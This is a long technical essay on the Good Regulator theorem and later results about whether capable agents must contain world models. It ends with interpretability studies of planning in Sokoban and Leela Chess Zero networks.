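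Entropy measures how unpredictable the outcome is, and it is zero when the same outcome always occurs. Conant and Ashby preferred it to a measure of error because it also works for outcomes that people can classify but not measure, such as the species of fish in a trawl.

The theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator always responds to a given state of the system with the same action. That is, R = h(S), where R is the regulator's action, S is the system's state and h is some function. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model because its actions are the system's states "as seen through a mapping h".

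For example, suppose half of all days are cold and half are warm, and a room's heating has three settings. A safety switch stops the room from getting hotter than 30 °C.

| Weather | Heating off | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 10 °C | 20 °C | 30 °C |
| Warm | 20 °C | 30 °C | 30 °C |

If a regulator chooses low on cold days and tosses a coin between off and low on warm days, the room is at 20 °C on three-quarters of days and at 30 °C on the rest, so the entropy is 0.81 bits. Because 20 °C is the more common outcome, making it even more common reduces the entropy. If the regulator chooses off on 80% of warm days, the entropy falls to 0.47 bits, and if it always chooses off on those days, the entropy is zero.

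The proof generalises this step. If a regulator mixes actions that lead to different outcomes in the same state, it can reduce the entropy by favouring whichever of those outcomes is more likely overall, so an optimal regulator never mixes such actions. It can still mix actions that have the same outcome. For instance, a regulator that always heats the room to 30 °C could choose randomly between low and high on warm days. Conant and Ashby call this unnecessary complexity, and removing it leaves one action for each state.

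### Why the title claims too much

The function h can be constant. A heater left on high every day keeps the room at exactly 30 °C, so it is an optimal regulator with a single action for each state, yet its setting contains no information about the weather. Thobani's example is a golf green that slopes so that every putt goes into the hole. A putter fixed at an angle of 63 degrees would count as a model of the hole's location. Conant and Ashby claim an isomorphism in their summary, which would match the states one to one, but their proof provides only a function. They admitted that adjusting the definitions might seem enough to make a claim like their title true, but they believed their own case was worth stating.

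The overheated room also shows that an outcome can have low entropy and still be bad. A reader commenting on Wentworth (2021), *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, imagined a regulator that can't reliably keep a city's streets clean but can reliably leave them full of rubbish. Doing nothing minimises the entropy, so it counts as good regulation. Thobani mentions one possible defence, that Conant and Ashby may have thought the hard part was keeping an outcome within a narrow range, and that where to put the range was a matter of choice.

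The theorem also covers only the simplest regulators. Conant and Ashby accept that others can be just as successful without being models. Thobani adds that "simplest" means free of unnecessary randomness, and that such a regulator may be harder to build than a slightly noisy one.

Finally, the proof assumes that the regulator can see the state of the system. According to Wentworth, this makes the conclusion rather empty, because a regulator that copied its input would count as a model. In the heating example, the regulator would need to know the weather, but a thermostat senses only the room's temperature. A reading of 20 °C could mean a cold day with the heating on low or a warm day with it off, so the reading doesn't determine S.

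Conant and Ashby knew that thermostats work differently, and distinguished regulators that respond to an error from regulators that respond to its cause. In their example, if a cow's blood cools, its brain makes the body generate more heat. But if cold air blows on the cow's skin, nerves there detect the cause, and its blood temperature rises without falling first. They called control by error "primitive" and inferior, since an error has to occur before the regulator can respond. Even the cruise control with an integrator loses some speed at the start of each hill. But regulators don't always need to detect causes, because a small or temporary error is often acceptable.

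### Storing information for a later task

Wentworth first repaired the theorem by giving the regulator only some evidence, X, about the system's state and having it maximise expected utility instead of minimising entropy. The simplest optimal regulator then depends only on the *posterior*, P(S|X), which is the probability of each state given the evidence. If two pieces of evidence lead to the same posterior, the regulator takes the same action for both. It therefore behaves as if it had calculated the posterior, but it need not do so.

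*A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* later proved a similar result for entropy and allowed chance to affect the outcome. Entropy is harder to handle because the best response to one observation depends on the responses to others. In the heating example, keeping the room at 20 °C on every cold day and 30 °C on every warm day gives zero entropy within each kind of weather but one bit overall.

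In the proof, a regulator mixes two actions after the same observation. The distribution of outcomes is then a weighted average of the distributions each action would produce alone. Its entropy is never lower than the same weighted average of the two entropies, so at least one of the actions would do at least as well alone. The post stresses that this result concerns the regulator's behaviour and doesn't reveal its internal structure. When a reader objected that the theorem doesn't cover real thermostats, the reply was that the set-up is a toy model.

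Wentworth's main repair to the theorem does concern the regulator's internal state. The regulator receives evidence X and stores a summary of it, M. It then receives a second input, Y, which determines the task, and must choose its action using only M and Y.

Suppose a gardener hears a forecast in the morning and leaves a note for a colleague, who will do one job in the evening. The forecast puts the chance of frost at 10%, 30% or 60%. Covering the plants costs £1 and saves £2 if there is a frost, so it is worth doing if the chance is above 50%. Draining a pipe costs £1 and saves £5, so it is worth doing above 20%.

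If the job is always to cover the plants, the gardener only has to write down whether to do it, and can leave the same note for forecasts of 10% and 30%. If the colleague might get either job, the gardener needs a different note for each forecast, because at 30% the colleague should drain the pipe but leave the plants uncovered. The gardener doesn't need to record whether the forecast came from the radio or a newspaper, since that affects neither decision.

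Wentworth proves the general version under four conditions:

- The regulator makes optimal decisions.
- It receives some information early and has to keep it until it acts.
- It stores as little information as possible.
- The later tasks are varied enough that, for any two different posteriors, at least one task calls for different actions.

The stored summaries then correspond one to one with the posteriors. This is why Wentworth calls M a model of the system.

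A one-to-one correspondence doesn't require M to state the probability. The gardener could write A, B or C on the note, and the letter B doesn't itself mean 30%. The colleague's choices don't reveal the number either, because they would be the same for any chance between 20% and 50%. Narrowing that range would take more jobs with different costs. M also describes the probable state of the system rather than the results of possible actions, so it is a belief but not a predictive model. The result doesn't apply to a thermostat, because a thermostat has one task and can take a new reading whenever it needs one.

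The theorem alone doesn't establish one reader's conclusion from Wentworth's post that neural networks trained on complex, open-ended tasks will build and use internal models. A trained network may make imperfect decisions and store more than it needs. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves a related result without assuming optimal decisions or minimal storage.

Suppose an agent has to bet on whether there will be a frost. The evening looks the same each time, but the morning's forecast put the chance at either 80% or 20%. If the agent remembers the forecast, it can win 80% of its bets in both cases. If its memory is the same after both forecasts, it has to use the same strategy after both. Always betting on frost wins 80% of the time after one forecast and 20% after the other, while tossing a coin wins half the time after both. With either strategy, the agent loses 37.5% of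 the success it could have had, averaged over the two forecasts. This loss is called its regret.

In general, let γ be the smallest distance between the relevant probabilities and one half, which is 0.3 here. Let q be how often the agent faces a bet where its memory fails to separate two such cases. Nayebi proves that

average regret ≥ q·2γ/(1 + 2γ)

An agent with less regret than this must have a memory that distinguishes more of these cases. The bound doesn't limit what else the agent stores, or how it stores anything. Nayebi also notes that the tests must not all have the same likely answer. Otherwise a constant policy could do well without remembering anything, which is the weakness of Conant and Ashby's theorem.

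### Reading beliefs into a thermostat

Virgo and colleagues take a different approach, based on attributed beliefs, which covers every regulator, including a thermostat. In their framework, an agent's internal state, x, determines its action. The action changes the environment's state, y, and produces a sensor reading, which then changes x. The good set, G, is the set of acceptable pairs (x, y). A good regulator needs a *regulating set*, which is a non-empty set of pairs inside G that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it.

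A simple thermostat has two states, on and off. The room warms by 1 °C a minute when the heating is on and cools at the same rate when it is off. The sensor reads "cold" at 20 °C or below, "hot" at 24 °C or above, and "fine" in between. The thermostat switches on at "cold", switches off at "hot" and otherwise stays as it is. The good set contains every pair of thermostat state and room temperature in which the temperature is between 19 and 25 °C.

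If the heating is on and the room is at 20 °C, the temperature rises to 24 °C, falls to 20 °C and the cycle repeats. The heating is on at 20, 21, 22 and 23 °C on the way up, and off at 24, 23, 22 and 21 °C on the way down. These eight pairs of temperature and heating state form a regulating set.

To get the thermostat's beliefs, the observer takes each internal state and lists the temperatures paired with it. When the thermostat is on, it "believes" that the room is between 20 and 23 °C, and when it is off, between 21 and 24 °C. For this to be a *consistent belief map*, each new belief must include every temperature that is still possible:

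| Present state and belief | Reading a minute later | Temperatures still possible | New state and belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| On, 20–23 °C | Fine | 21–23 °C | On, 20–23 °C |
| On, 20–23 °C | Hot | 24 °C | Off, 21–24 °C |
| Off, 21–24 °C | Fine | 21–23 °C | Off, 21–24 °C |
| Off, 21–24 °C | Cold | 20 °C | On, 20–23 °C |

All four rows pass the test. In the second row, a perfect reasoner would know that the room is at exactly 24 °C, but the thermostat's new belief is vaguer. Virgo and colleagues allow this kind of forgetting. A device with more internal states could count the minutes since it last switched and so have a belief about the exact temperature.

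Their theorem is that an agent is a good regulator, with a given good set and regulating set, exactly when the beliefs read off in this way meet three conditions. The beliefs update consistently, at least one internal state has a belief that could be true, and the goal is met in every situation the agent believes possible. Each condition corresponds to part of the definition of a regulating set. The beliefs update consistently because the system never leaves the set, at least one belief could be true because the set isn't empty, and the beliefs guarantee the goal because the set lies inside G.

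The goal can also concern the agent itself. For an animal that regulates its own body temperature, the good set would restrict the animal's state rather than its surroundings. The observer would still attribute beliefs about the surroundings to the animal, so even a system that regulates only itself has an attributed model of its environment.

A thermostat wired backwards fails this test. It switches on at "hot" and off at "cold", so the room eventually goes outside 19–25 °C from any starting point. No regulating set exists, so no beliefs about the actual room can both update consistently and guarantee the goal.

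### Trivial models and the observer's choices

The doorstop does pass. Its one unchanging belief, that the house is somewhere in the regulating set, stays true because the house never leaves that set. However complicated the house is, none of that complexity corresponds to any difference inside the doorstop. Virgo and colleagues contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs about a case change with every clue.

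The two-state thermostat is much closer to the doorstop than to the detective. Its two beliefs both include 21, 22 and 23 °C, so switching state replaces only one of the four temperatures. Updating the beliefs also depends on the fact that heating warms the room by a degree a minute, which the observer supplies and no part of the thermostat represents.

Virgo and colleagues identify three choices the observer has to make: where the agent ends and the environment begins, what the agent is trying to do, and how it does it. Changing these choices can change the beliefs the observer attributes to the agent. The largest regulating set for the same thermostat includes temperatures the room could start from but never returns to. An observer who used that set would attribute a belief of 19–24 °C when the heating is on, instead of 20–23 °C. An observer who wanted the room to stay between 20 and 22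 °C would conclude that the thermostat isn't a good regulator.

The beliefs an observer attributes to a thermostat depend on the goal the observer attributes to it. In Kennaway's example, a candle makes the sensor read 5 °C too high, so the room cycles between 15 and 19 °C. One observer can say that the thermostat wants 19–25 °C but wrongly believes the room is between 20 and 24 °C. Another can say that it wants 15–19 °C and is right about the temperature. Both sets of beliefs update consistently, and both descriptions fit the same behaviour. Someone who knew what the designer intended would choose the first, but no one could choose it from the behaviour alone.

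Virgo and colleagues suggest ways to reduce the observer's role, such as considering every possible choice or scoring the interpretations numerically. For living things, the good set might be all the states in which the organism still exists. These are only proposals, and survival is an unsuitable goal for a thermostat, which can stay intact even when the room is freezing.

### Are models everywhere, or is the word too cheap?

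On the more favourable reading, the embodied-agent theorem vindicates Conant and Ashby's intuition. It applies to every regulator that meets a minimal definition of success, even if the regulator is complex or observes only part of the system. The attributed beliefs also depend on real patterns in how the device and its surroundings change, which is why the backwards thermostat fails. Virgo and colleagues think their result may rehabilitate the idea of a model even for researchers who study only behaviour and dynamics. But they reject Conant and Ashby's practical conclusion that designers should always start by building a model.

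Thobani thinks that Conant and Ashby's definition of "model" is too broad and prefers a stricter one, in which a model has to make predictions that represent things in the target system and that the agent can use to guide its behaviour. The heater that is always on high fails this test, and so does the two-state thermostat, which responds to each reading without predicting the next one.

The objection also applies to the embodied-agent theorem if people use it to explain success. The theorem is an equivalence, so saying that a device has an attributed model that guarantees its goal is the same as saying that it regulates. Attributing the model therefore can't explain why the device regulates, or be evidence that it contains a structural or predictive model. An attributed model can still be a useful summary, especially for something like the detective, but its usefulness depends on how much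 the beliefs vary, and the theorem doesn't require any minimum variation.

The results from Wentworth and Nayebi are harder to dismiss as wordplay, because they require an agent's internal state to differ in particular ways. An agent whose memory is the same after both frost forecasts fails a test that it could pass with a better memory. The thermostat's task doesn't require memory, because a simpler version that turned the heating on at 22 °C or below and off at 23 °C or above would keep the room between 19 and 25 °C using only its latest reading.

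## The theorem that general agents contain world models

An agent's memory can distinguish two frost forecasts without recording what any action would lead to. Richens and colleagues do extract information about what actions would lead to, by recovering a predictive model from an agent's choices. They present their theorem as an answer to Brooks.

### What the theorem assumes

The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always knows which one it is in. Each action leads to other states with fixed probabilities, and the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. The agent is deterministic, so it always takes the same action given the same history and goal.

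The simplest goals are to reach one of a set of acceptable states now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals combine these in a fixed order, or allow the agent to complete any one of several such sequences. The *depth* of a goal, n, is the number of steps in its longest sequence. A competent agent has a low failure rate, δ, which means that for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If the best possible policy would repair a machine half the time, an agent with δ = 0.04 must repair it at least 48% of the time.

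Let P be the true probability that a certain action leads from one state to another. The theorem is that the agent's policy determines an estimate of P whose error is at most

√(2P(1 − P)/[(n − 1)(1 − δ)])

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.04, this error bound is about 0.10 at depth 51 and 0.02 at depth 1,001. Greater depth can also compensate for frequent failure. At depth 1,001, an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate (δ = 0.9) still determines P to within 0.07.

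For rare events, however, the error can be larger than the probability itself. If P is 0.01, the error at depth 51 can be 0.02, so a competent agent may know almost nothing about such events.

### The proof as a series of bets

The proof uses goals that work like bets. Suppose a robot faces a door that sticks, so that each push has a 0.3 probability of opening it, after which it swings shut. The robot's goal is either to turn left, then push the door ten times and have it open at most k times, or to turn right, then push it ten times and have it open more than k times. Its first action commits it to one of these options, and after that it can only keep returning to the door and pushing.

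| k | At most k openings | More than k openings | Better first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% | Right |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | Right |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | Left |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | Left |

A perfect agent switches from right to left at k = 3, which it would do only if the door's chance of opening were between about 0.26 and 0.36. Anyone who watches the robot's first actions can therefore estimate that chance without touching the door. More pushes narrow the range. Each push adds two steps to the goal, one for getting to the door and pushing it and one for the result. The first turn adds one more step, so a goal with 25 pushes has a depth of 51.

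An imperfect agent may switch at a different k from a perfect one. With a failure rate of 40%, the robot could already turn left at k = 2, because its 38% chance of success would be just over 60% of the best possible chance, 62%. It could not turn left at k = 1 or right at k = 3, so its choices still restrict what the probability can be. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome gives a complete table of probabilities, which is a predictive model of the environment.

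The argument does not depend on the agent's training or internal design. The theorem also avoids a weakness of older results that fit beliefs and desires to behaviour. Richens and colleagues point out that some set of beliefs and desires may fit even an agent that acts at random. Their own estimate has to match the real environment, unlike beliefs fitted to behaviour.

### Why a thermostat escapes

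Another theorem in the same paper covers agents that are perfect at immediate goals, which they must achieve with their next step. Such an agent's policy puts no limit on any single transition probability. For example, if a robot must get one of two doors open at the next step, its choice shows which door is more likely to open, but it would choose the same door whether the chances were 2% and 1% or 98% and 97%. The proof uses the extreme case of an environment in which every action has the same effects, so every policy is perfect at immediate goals, whatever the probabilities are.

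A thermostat needs only this kind of comparison. When the room is too cold, heating is more likely than not heating to bring it back into range, and the thermostat can act on that without any figure for how fast the room warms. The goal of holding a temperature for a month can be broken up into immediate goals as long as the best action for the next minute is also the best for the month. That condition would fail in a building where the heat arrived an hour late.

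No thermostat is perfect at every immediate goal, so strictly the theorem about such agents doesn't describe it exactly. More basically, the theorem doesn't apply because a thermostat can't be given a bet. Its dial accepts only temperatures, so nobody can ask it to choose between getting three warm evenings out of ten and getting four out of ten.

The bacterium and the fielder are between these cases, because each has one goal that takes many steps. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculated how much an agent with a single long-term goal reveals. They start from complete ignorance, with every possible set of transition probabilities equally likely. Each possible policy is then the best one in an equal share of environments. With S states and A actions there are A^S policies, so learning which is best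 provides exactly

S·log₂A bits

of information about the environment. This holds for any reward that differs between at least two states, whether the agent adds up its rewards over a fixed period, discounts later ones or maximises their long-run average.

For 20 states and 5 actions, the result is 46 bits. A full description of such an environment takes 1,900 independent probabilities, so the policy provides about a fortieth of a bit for each. Writing the policy down also takes 46 bits. The result therefore establishes that the policy and the environment share information, which is the weakest sense of "model". An agent with one goal can act perfectly while its policy reveals very little about most of its world.

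### Recovering a model from an agent

Richens and colleagues tested their method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action had at most five possible outcomes. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random wandering, with ten agents for each amount of experience. The test used simpler bets than the proof, such as whether an action would succeed several times in a row or fail several times in a row. The table gives the average error in the recovered probabilities:

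| Maximum goal depth | After 500 steps of experience | After 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.034 |
| 200 | 0.155 | 0.031 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed some goals completely, so δ equals 1 and the theorem guarantees nothing. The method still worked because the agents did well on average.

The errors level off at greater depths, probably because deeper goals reveal the agent's own estimates more precisely but can't correct them. Each agent learned an explicit model from its wandering and used it to plan, although the recovery method didn't use that model. The experiment therefore shows that the method can extract a model known to be there, but it doesn't test whether agents from model-free training have one.

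### Weaker assumptions

Three papers from 2026 relax the theorem's assumptions. Cifuentes allows the agent to act partly at random, as long as its failure rate is below one half. This limit is needed because a robot that chose left or right by tossing a coin would win half its bets whatever the door was like, so its choices would reveal nothing about the door. Randomness also weakens the guarantee. For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.04, the largest possible error at depth 51 rises from 0.10 to 0.18.

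Cifuentes also needs far fewer goals, because bets with only two sequences are enough. "At most three openings in ten pushes" is a long list of alternatives, one for each order in which the openings could occur. With 25 pushes, the two sides of such a bet contain 33,554,432 sequences in total. For the sticky door, one opening (30%) is less likely than three failures in a row (34%) but more likely than four (24%). A perfect agent's choices in these two bets would place the door's chance of opening between 0.28 and 0.32, a narrower range than the one from ten pushes.

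The theorem also extends to agents that see only part of their surroundings. It holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals still refer to the real states, so the agent can achieve a goal without ever finding out that it has. Cifuentes notes that if the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an agent in such a featureless world could perform perfectly without knowing any of the probabilities.

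Nayebi avoids this by using bets on future observations. The frost example showed that an agent needs a memory to do well at them. Recovering the agent's predictions is harder, because the observer can't put the agent back in the same situation ten times and vary k. Even perfect answers to every bet at even odds may not determine the probabilities, since they show only which outcome is more likely. Nayebi therefore offers a lottery as the alternative to the bet. If an agent prefers betting on frost to a lottery with a 65% chance of winning, but prefers a 75% lottery to betting on frost, it puts the chance of frost between 65% and 75%. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and no mistakes, this determines each prediction to within 0.05. If the average regret is 1%, the typical error can be as large as 0.15.

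For fully observed environments, Nayebi requires the agent to do well only on average, rather than on every goal. This comes closer to explaining why the recovery experiment worked. But in this version, extra depth can't make up for mistakes. If the average regret is 4%, the guaranteed upper bound on the average error never falls below 0.04, however many attempts each bet involves.

### Models that are accurate in places

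Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) object in *World Models in Pieces* that no realistic agent is competent everywhere. They prove that every imperfect deterministic agent that considers only the present state and the goal will exceed any fixed failure rate once the goals are deep enough. Small faults accumulate, so an agent that carries out a repeatable step 1% less reliably than it could has only half the best possible chance of success after 69 repetitions. The original theorem suggests that a long enough horizon makes the model as accurate as you like, but this requires the failure rate δ to stay fixed as the goal depth n grows, which these imperfect agents can't achieve across all goals.

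Lu and colleagues therefore examine one transition at a time. They give the agent bets whose best chance of success depends on that transition alone, such as exactly three openings against exactly four. If its failure rate on these bets is at most δ, the error for N attempts is no more than

1/[2(N + 1)(1 − 2δ)] + δP(1 − P)/(1 − 2δ)

With 25 attempts, δ = 0.04 and P = 0.5, this is about 0.03, compared with 0.10 from the original theorem. The result holds even if the agent performs very badly elsewhere. However, the examiner needs to know the true probability, or a good estimate of it, to check that the agent qualifies. The method is therefore suitable for auditing an agent in a simulator, but not for learning about an unfamiliar world from the agent.

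They tried the check in a maze with 625 positions. When they put a key and a door at places where the agent had passed the check, it collected the key and reached the door by a nearly optimal route. When they put a pen and paper at places where it had failed, it wandered and often got stuck in loops. This agent also planned with an explicit model, so the result shows that the check can find the accurate parts of a model, not that every capable agent has one.

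It is hard to infer what the world is like from the behaviour of an agent that performs badly. Lu and colleagues prove that one can construct a false model of the world in which the same behaviour would count as competent. They also note that an agent with a good model could perform badly because it plans badly.

In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) similarly prove that an agent able to carry out language instructions across many tasks must have a predictive model of part of its world, namely the states and actions that matter for achieving what the user wants. In simulated tabletop tasks, planning with such partial models searched fewer options and earned more reward than planning with full models.

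### Are the bets really goals?

The theorem's goals are close to prediction questions. When a robot must choose between at most three openings and more than three, its first turn is in effect a prediction of how often the door will open. Cifuentes's proof shows that the agent only needs to think about this first action. It can then move entirely at random and still do as well as possible, because it has unlimited time and will eventually return to the door often enough. Cifuentes adds that the result might fail if slow success counted for less, since the agent would then need to move sensibly.

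On this view, the theorem is less surprising than the paper's title suggests, because an agent that correctly answers enough questions about what will happen must have the information needed to answer them. Harwood and colleagues call this class of goals unnatural. A robot could be excellent at cleaning, cooking and repairs but bad at comparing the chances of three and four openings, just as many good drivers are bad at probability.

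One reply is that if an agent can pursue any goal described to it, these bets are among its goals, and the theorem applies. Another is that some ordinary decisions have the same form. For example, the maintenance robot's choice between a repair and an engineer gives evidence about its chances with each. Richens and colleagues also expect that other sets of tasks would be enough to prove the result. Nobody has yet shown that a useful robot's everyday tasks form such a set, so for now the theorem supports the conditional claim that if agents weigh risks well across many long tasks, they must have information about those risks. How much they must have depends on which risks the tasks make them compare. Nayebi also accepts this limit, noting that no theorem can show that an agent must distinguish states that its goals never test.

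### A table of answers

The theorem places no limits on how an agent produces its choices. An agent could look up each goal in an enormous table and take the action listed there. If the table is right, the agent passes every test, although it never predicts anything while it runs.

*Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) replies that such a table would be impossibly large in any complex setting, and that the agent could only interpolate crudely on unfamiliar inputs or new kinds of goal. The point about size is correct if the agent must handle every goal. With 20 states and 5 actions, there are 100 state-action pairs. A goal can specify any set of these pairs, so there are more than 10³⁰ goals before any are put in sequence.

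But the proof doesn't use every goal. For the same environment, 25 attempts at each of 2,000 transitions require about 50,000 bets. An agent could pass the whole examination by looking up its answers in a table of 50,000 first moves, plus 400 entries giving the way back to each state. That table would fit easily on a memory card. So passing is no evidence that an agent computes its answers. Evidence of that would have to come from goals that the agent's builder could not have listed in advance.

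The table also shows what the theorem does establish. Its entries for the sticky door would read right, right, right and then left from k = 3 onwards, and the point where they change gives the door's probability. Whoever filled in the table needed that information, and an observer can still recover it from the entries. By the definition that Richens and colleagues use, the table therefore contains a world model. But it provides no way to use the door's probability for a goal that isn't in the table, and the ability to do so is the main reason for wanting a world model.

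Richens and colleagues state a similar limit. They prove that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan, and they make no claim about what the agent knows in any deeper sense. Their method can also underestimate an agent, because one with a good model that plans badly would lose bets and appear to know less than it does. If one assumes that the agent acts almost as well as possible according to its own model, the same questions can be used to recover that model, whether or not it is accurate. This version assumes that the agent has a model, so it can't be evidence for one.

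The recovered model also leaves out some causal information. Suppose a warning light and an alarm always come on together. An agent can achieve every goal in its present environment without knowing whether the light triggers the alarm or the alarm triggers the light. If someone disconnected the light, the agent would need to know this. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to a changed environment takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same environment.

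### Does behaviour imply agent-like structure?

Harwood and colleagues connect their work to the *agent-like structure problem*, the question of whether a system that reliably steers distant parts of the world into a small range of outcomes must contain a world model and a search process as separate parts. A part is separate if it exchanges only limited kinds of information with the rest of the system. The search process, for example, would receive a goal and return a plan. A proof that such systems must have these separate parts would matter to anyone who wants to inspect a capable system and read or change its goal, because it would mean that there is a distinct part to look for.

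The theorem about general agents doesn't solve this problem, because it concerns behaviour, and behaviour can't show whether a system has a separate model, as the merged filter and regulator illustrated. We couldn't infer from that merged rule which *process* it suits, but we can for a policy that does well on many bets, because only one set of probabilities fits its choices closely. We still can't infer whether any part of the agent represents those probabilities separately.

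Some proposed counterexamples to the conjecture about agent-like structure are too fragile to count. A program that exploits an unknown security flaw could take over computers worldwide without modelling anything, but it would stop working once someone fixed the flaw. A virus can leave a whole population coughing, but only until people become immune. A thermostat can hold a room's temperature against changes in the weather, but not against someone who cuts its wires. Supporters of the conjecture therefore require the system to succeed against many kinds of interference, including clever ones. Evolution is harder to dismiss, because populations keep adapting to new obstacles even though evolution has no obvious component that stores a model or makes plans.

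Another counterexample is an algorithm that mixes modelling with planning. It starts with a rough plan and generates a few possible models of the world from its data. It then adjusts the plan slightly to do better in those models, discards them and repeats the process. With enough repetitions, it should arrive at the same plan as an agent that first builds the best model it can and then searches for a plan. Inspecting its memory would never reveal a lasting model of the world. The algorithm still uses models at every step, so it is a counterexample only to the claim that agents must store a separate model. It also needs more computation than the ordinary design. If keeping a separate model usually saves computation, training under tight limits on size and time might favour agents that do so, but nobody has proved this.

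## Networks that play Sokoban and chess or give directions

No theorem establishes what training must leave inside a network, but researchers can examine trained networks directly. They mostly use two methods. The first, *probing*, which Pan and colleagues used on their simulated humanoid, fits a simple formula, usually a weighted sum, to recover a quantity from the network's internal activity. To check that the formula isn't computing the quantity by itself, researchers fit the same kind of formula to the raw input or to an untrained network.

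A successful probe shows only that the network's activity carries information about the quantity. A thermostat's casing also carries information about the room's temperature, although it plays no part in controlling it. *Intervention* tests whether the network uses the information, by changing the activity and observing how the network's behaviour changes, if at all. Kennaway's candle was an intervention on a thermostat. Warming the sensor made the room colder.

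### Plans in a Sokoban network

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares in a walled grid. The player can't pull, so a box in a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that learned the game through model-free training over 250 million moves on 8-by-8 boards with four boxes.

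The network is recurrent, meaning it carries activity over from one move to the next. Each of its three layers stores 32 numbers for every square of the board. Before each move, the network updates all three layers three times, and each round of updates is called a *tick*. Networks of this design solve more puzzles when they get extra ticks before the first move. The extra ticks seem to give them time to plan, but they might also improve the results of learned rules of thumb.

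For each square, Bush and colleagues probed for the direction from which the player will next step onto it and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Either answer could be "never." Each probe used only the 32 numbers that one layer stored for that square, and it did far better than a probe of the raw board. When drawn as arrows, the answers usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets.

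Several paths grew at once over successive ticks, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. On some boards the network first marked an obvious route that turned out to be blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the player stand still for five steps, which gave the network 15 more ticks, the arrows predicted more accurately what the player later did.

To test whether the arrows guide the player, Bush and colleagues built boards with a short route and a long one. The network normally took the short route. A fitted probe has 32 weights for each answer. The researchers added those for "never" to the network's activity on the short route, and those for the appropriate direction to its activity at the start of the long one. They counted a success only if the player then solved the puzzle by the long route.

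| Layer altered | Player walked the long way | Player pushed the box the long way |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 56.2% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 72.7% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 80.6% |

Random weights of similar size succeeded 4% to 34% of the time. The arrows therefore guide the player. But they record what the network is going to do, while a predictive model would also cover what would happen if the network did something else.

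### How the network builds a plan

Later work on a similar network, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), found something closer to a predictive model. The network's three layers each store 32 numbers per square, which makes 96 channels, and people can read the plan directly from 59 of them, without probes. For example, a high value for a square in a "box right" channel means that a box there will go right. Wiping what these 59 channels had stored from earlier steps lowered the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%. Wiping the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, and wiping 37 randomly chosen plan channels lowered it by 41.3%.

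Because the channels were readable, the researchers could work out what the weights between them do:

1. Some weights respond to the picture of the board and start short paths next to boxes and targets.
2. Others extend the paths. Activity in the "box right" channel at one square raises the same channel at the next square to the right, and a matching set of weights extends paths backwards from the targets.
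3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activity. The extending weights carry it back along the path and erase the last few steps, so that another route can take over.
4. Where two directions compete for the same square, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

The weights in the second step shift activity by one square in the direction a push would move a box, so they encode what a push does. The negative activity encodes where a push would fail. Training by reward alone therefore left part of a predictive model in the network. The weights that encode a push also carry out the search, so this partial model isn't separate from the search.

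Changing the channels directly also worked better than the earlier method of using probes. It succeeded in redirecting the player's own movement 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for the probes. The probes had given weight to channels that merely varied along with the plan. For box movements the gap was small (86.3% against 82.5%).

Taufeeque and colleagues understood the weights well enough to predict some odd behaviour. The reward deducted 0.1 for each step, but the plan channels don't record the length of a path. The network tends to choose short paths because they usually join up first, and the researchers used this to make the player take the longer of two paths. They also got a network trained only on 10-by-10 boards to solve a 40-by-40 puzzle by making the weights that extend paths 1.4 times as strong.

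The network's design helped it: its activations are laid out like the board, and it applies the same weights at every square, so it didn't have to learn that a push works the same way everywhere. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a Sokoban network with a different design and in a simplified Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

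### Chess without search

Chess programs normally search through possible moves and replies before choosing a move. Leela Chess Zero combines search with a network that suggests moves, and the network plays well even without search. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, put the network's rating on the website Lichess above 2600. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, measured ratings between 2099 and 2306, depending on the time limit, with a bot that chose its first five moves partly at random.

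The chess network learned by imitation. An earlier version played games against itself, using search to choose its moves, and the new network was trained to match how much of the search had gone to each move. Because the search looked ahead using the rules of chess, the network was copying the results of planning, whereas the Sokoban network learned only from its reward.

Jenner and colleagues collected about 22,500 puzzles that the chess network solves and a weaker one doesn't. In one, White puts a knight on g6, a pawn has to capture it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. A network that looks ahead should be using information about h4 before any piece has moved. This network keeps separate activity for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could replace one square's activity with activity from a slightly altered board. In the tenth of the 15 layers, doing this to the square of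 the player's second move reduced the odds of the right first move by an amount equivalent to a fall in probability from 50% to 13%. For the most influential of the remaining squares, the average effect was equivalent to a fall from 50% to 37%. A probe identified the player's second move from the network's activity in 92% of the puzzles, against 15% for an untrained copy of the network.

They also found 78 components that connect squares the way a knight, bishop or rook moves. Blocking the relevant piece's components at the square where it would land often made the network much less likely to choose the right move. Like the Sokoban network's extending weights, these components contain part of the rules of the game.

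*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) traced the look-ahead further, to the player's third move and, faintly, the fourth. How strongly later moves mattered depended on the type of position. The network also considers more than one line of play. When there were two good lines, disrupting the squares involved in one often made the network choose the other.

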